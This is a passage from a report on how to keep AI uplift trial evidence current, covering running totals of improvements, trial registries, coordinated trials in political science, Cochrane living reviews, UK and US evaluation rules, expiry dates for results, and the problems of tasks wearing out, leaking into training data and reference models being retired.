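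IDinsight warns that adding up the improvements involves strong assumptions. One reason for caution is that luck can inflate the total. Suppose a company tests 20 changes to its app that make no difference to learning, each with a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations in test scores, and keeps the ten that happen to come out ahead. Those ten will seem to add about 0.04 each on average, so the running total will rise by 0.4 although pupils have gained nothing. That is more than the total gain of 0.26 found in the AI-guided learning trial in Sierra Leone. Before quoting a running total, a department should ask for a direct test of the current version against the one in the original trial.

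IDinsight also suggests running another full trial when the users have changed, or when their results without the product would now be different, for example because school reforms have raised everyone's scores. Another reason is that the product does much more than before, as when a mathematics tutor starts teaching science. A third is that people use the product differently, because the novelty has worn off or pupils have learned to pass its tests without learning the material.

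### Registries, task libraries and common rules

The Center for Global Development wants researchers to upload their halfway and final results to a public registry, so that officials don't have to wait for the paper. It also proposes a registry of pilots that were never expanded, with prizes for verified entries. It cites mobile health projects in Uganda as a warning, because pilots there had become so common by 2012 that the government suspended them. Each entry on an AI trial would list the models used, the running costs and any extra training the team gave the models.

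Final results would be more useful than halfway ones, which are noisier and could influence people still taking part. Researchers also gain little from reporting that a pilot failed, and someone would have to pay for the checking and the prizes. Funders could help by withholding part of each grant until the team uploads its results. They are well placed to do this, since Anthropic alone has committed $200 million to large trials of pilots and programmes, not all of them about AI.

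The Center also supports the economist John List's idea of testing a version that a government could afford to run at scale, and would add it to trials as a third group. This version might use a cheaper model, one that works on most phones, or supervision by an ordinary official instead of a specialist. Dividing the same participants among three groups instead of two raises the standard error of each comparison by about 22%. But a cheap model with public weights could also serve as the reference model, because nobody can withdraw it.

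The 16 practitioners in Paskov and colleagues' study focused on what trials could share. Several organisations could contribute tasks to a common library, so that no team has to pay to design them all. Before a trial, its organisers would ask experts and decision-makers how well each task represents the real activity and what different results would mean. Trials in common settings, such as academic research, would also use standard comparison groups, with an agreed list of the tools that people without AI may use.

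They also want AI companies to guarantee that a model won't change during a trial, and to give researchers access to fixed versions, in a secure facility if necessary. Only one of the 16 worked for an AI company, so the interviews give little idea of whether companies would agree. The interviewees also suggest a step that would require less of companies. Many already release a product to some customers before others, and if they planned the order with researchers, the customers still waiting could serve as a comparison group.

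*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* goes furthest towards a common standard, with 33 guidelines. Under the guideline on combining studies, researchers should report each group's size, average and spread, the exact *p*-value, and data on individual participants where possible. The paper also cites research in which repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically found effects less than half as large as the originals. A surprising first trial therefore needs a planned repeat as well as a careful report.

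Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, as their developers acknowledge. The developers also concede that the guidelines are demanding and hard to adopt in part, because they depend on one another. They expect acceptance to take about a decade, which would be some 30 generations of AI models at the current pace. In the meantime, even a ten-person pilot can report its task, model version and basic figures for each group, which is enough for someone to combine it with other trials.

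### Coordinated trials in political science

Political scientists have already organised trials in this way. Since 2013, the research network Evidence in Governance and Politics (EGAP) has run the Metaketa Initiative, in which several teams test similar ideas in different places at the same time. *Beyond the Metaketa Initiative*, by Wilke, Leaver and colleagues, describes its main features as registering plans in advance, coordinating the teams and using the same procedures at each site.

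The first round tested whether giving voters information about politicians helps them hold those politicians to account. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019) combined the trials in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, using an analysis they had registered beforehand. The findings were null, and the joint plan made it much harder for any team to leave a disappointing result unpublished or to lead with a more flattering one. Devex's *What works* reports that an official at the National Democratic Institute, which supports democracy programmes abroad, was most interested in the questions the null findings left open, such as when voters should get the information and how much they need.

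Later rounds covered other subjects, and the UK's development ministry paid for three of them, according to EGAP's *DFID Presentation* (2020). One project reported a more positive result in *Women's Group Empowerment Can Increase Political Participation* (Coppock, Hyde and colleagues, 2025), which presented preliminary evidence from five coordinated experiments.

Coordination is slow and takes many people. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019) recount in *Information, Accountability, and Cumulative Learning* that the first round occupied 31 researchers for several years. EGAP (2020) also acknowledges in its field guide for the initiative that academics have professional reasons not to repeat each other's work, so a field may draw broad conclusions from one pioneering study.

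AI researchers could use the same method to measure between-study variation, which officials currently have to guess. If five laboratories ran the same task with the same model in the same month, any differences in their results beyond chance would come from the laboratories and their participants. Five laboratories would still give only a rough estimate. If the standard deviation of their effects was 5 points, the true standard deviation across laboratories in general could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 points. A series also has to move faster than the first Metaketa round did, which probably means keeping a team and an approved plan ready between rounds.

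### Living reviews in medicine

Somebody also has to combine the trials and keep the summary current. Medical researchers try to do this with living reviews, which they update as new studies appear. The health research network Cochrane produced 25 of them on Covid-19. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* found that 13 had no updates, eight had one, and four had more than one. In June 2023 the Cochrane Library still labelled 20 of the 25 as living, including at least eight that had never been updated. However, nine had first appeared in 2022 or 2023, and some of these may not have been due for an update.

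Ordinary reviews are updated less often. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* found that only 37% of Cochrane's reviews of treatments had ever been updated, typically after nearly five years. Almost half of the Covid-19 reviews were updated within about three years, so the living format probably sped up updates, although the urgency of the pandemic must have helped.

Other living reviews have had similar trouble. *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews* found a median of two published versions across 76 reviews. Among those with a planned schedule, 42% had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update, and none of the 76 had published a notice that it was no longer living, according to *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature*. The work took some authors five minutes a month and others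 32 hours. Teams also duplicated each other's efforts, producing three living reviews of how well Covid-19 vaccines work.

There are still so few uplift trials that one small team could follow them all. Because the products keep changing, the team would have to record the model and date for each result and give older results less weight. It could use the reference groups in a linked series to work out how much less weight to give them.

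### Rules on repeating an evaluation

Under the UK Government's guidance on AI interventions, departments should run quick tests while they try out a system and a comprehensive evaluation once everyone has it. They should then repeat the evaluation at regular intervals, with quick tests of changes in between. They should also evaluate a system again if it changes significantly or if staff use it for something new. The report should name the model.

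The guidance lets the department judge what counts as "significantly", and a supplier can change the model without the department doing anything. Microsoft plans to switch on Anthropic's models by default for UK Copilot users on 9 December. That is a significant change by any ordinary reading, so a department that relies on its 2024 Copilot trial should at least run a quick test of the new version.

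The government can collect the results in its Evaluation Registry, where the Cabinet Office has entered 90 of its programmes. The Cabinet Office also now requires an evaluation plan before it approves spending. In May 2026 the Treasury revised the Magenta Book, its manual on evaluation. HM Treasury's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) describes new advice on registering plans in advance and on adapting programmes through repeated small tests. The changes on AI mostly concern evaluators' own use of AI. If every registry entry on an AI tool included the model's version and the test dates, officials could quickly find results that need repeating.

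American federal agencies have firmer obligations. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) explains that a White House memo from April 2025 requires them to test "high-impact" AI in realistic conditions before using it and to monitor it afterwards for changes. But monitoring only the tool they use won't show whether free alternatives have caught up with it.

Agencies must also make sure their contracts allow testing. Ho and his co-authors describe a prominent law school that nearly bought an AI system under a licence forbidding any "test or review". The company removed the clause after last-minute negotiations. A buyer who accepted such a clause could not legally repeat a trial after an update.

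Rules for AI developers deal with model changes more directly. California's SB 53 requires a new public report when a company releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model, and large developers must explain how they decide what is substantial. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice promise, with some exceptions, to update the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Companies' own safety frameworks can contain similar triggers. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. None of these rules requires a new trial with human participants, so a company can comply by rerunning benchmarks.

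### Expiry dates and review clauses

A briefing could give every trial result an expiry date, after which officials would need a new reason to rely on it. The updating rule with a term for age suggests how to choose one. A trial's weight falls to half of what it was when new after

$$t=\frac{v+s^2+\tau^2}{q}$$

years. With the illustrative figures for METR's early-2025 trial, that is about 19 months. If AI's effect drifted faster, with a *q* of 0.36, it would be about five months, and with a *q* of 0.01 it would be more than 14 years. Nobody knows *q* well enough to treat the answer as exact, but an official who writes down a date has to say how fast they think things are changing.

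The expiry date should also depend on what the trial found, since null results usually go out of date sooner than results showing that a model can do something. A safety institute could let a null result expire after a year, or as soon as a new model beats the tested one by an agreed margin on a relevant benchmark.

Medical publishers already set limits of this kind. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* reports that the *BMJ* gives a living review two years, after which the journal's editors and the review's authors decide whether to continue. The paper also describes its team's own review, which they decided to stop once its estimates were stable or the question no longer mattered.

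Lawmakers who put a review clause in a rule need to decide what happens if nobody carries out the review. Living reviews show how easily people miss deadlines that have no consequences. Suppose a regulator exempts some models from a biological safeguard because a trial found no uplift. Companies have a reason to help pay for the next trial if the exemption ends automatically, but a reason to delay it if the exemption continues until someone objects. Automatic continuation may suit a cheap office tool, because cancelling a useful licence over a late evaluation would do more harm than keeping a mediocre one for a few more months.

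### Tasks that wear out and models that disappear

Tasks reused across a series of trials will eventually become too easy to show much improvement. If 97% of people succeed with one model, the next model can raise the success rate by at most 3 percentage points, however much better it is. Exam boards deal with this by changing some questions each year and keeping others so that results can be compared across years, and a task library could do the same. A task that has become too easy still tells a safety institute that novices can now do the work. Active Site's full sequence was far from too easy in 2025, when about one person in 17 completed it.

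Tasks can also leak into the data that companies use to train new models, which then do well because they were trained on the answers. A fixed reference model helps detect this because it can't learn from tasks that leaked after its training. If people with the newest model beat the reference group by 20 points on old tasks but by only 8 on fresh ones of the same kind, leakage may explain much of the difference. Keeping tasks secret would prevent some leakage, but it conflicts with the 2026 guidelines, which recommend that researchers publish all their materials. A library could publish tasks as it retires them.

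Old models are harder to keep. A company may stop running a model because it needs the computers for newer ones, and a safety institute may not want a dangerous model to stay in use without safeguards. Before a reference model is retired, researchers can link the old results to the new by running one round with both it and its replacement, though the extra comparison adds some error. A model with public weights avoids the problem if it is good enough for people to take seriously.

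A standard that turns out to measure the wrong thing is harder to deal with. If researchers had agreed in early 2025 to judge coding tools by the time each task takes, the measure would have been sensible then, but agents soon made it unreliable. A common task can also cover only one route to a result. As one practitioner told Paskov and colleagues, finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others. Researchers can reduce both risks by agreeing on a few shared outcomes and adding their own. When they replace a shared outcome, they should measure both the old and new ones in at least one round, as they would with a reference model.
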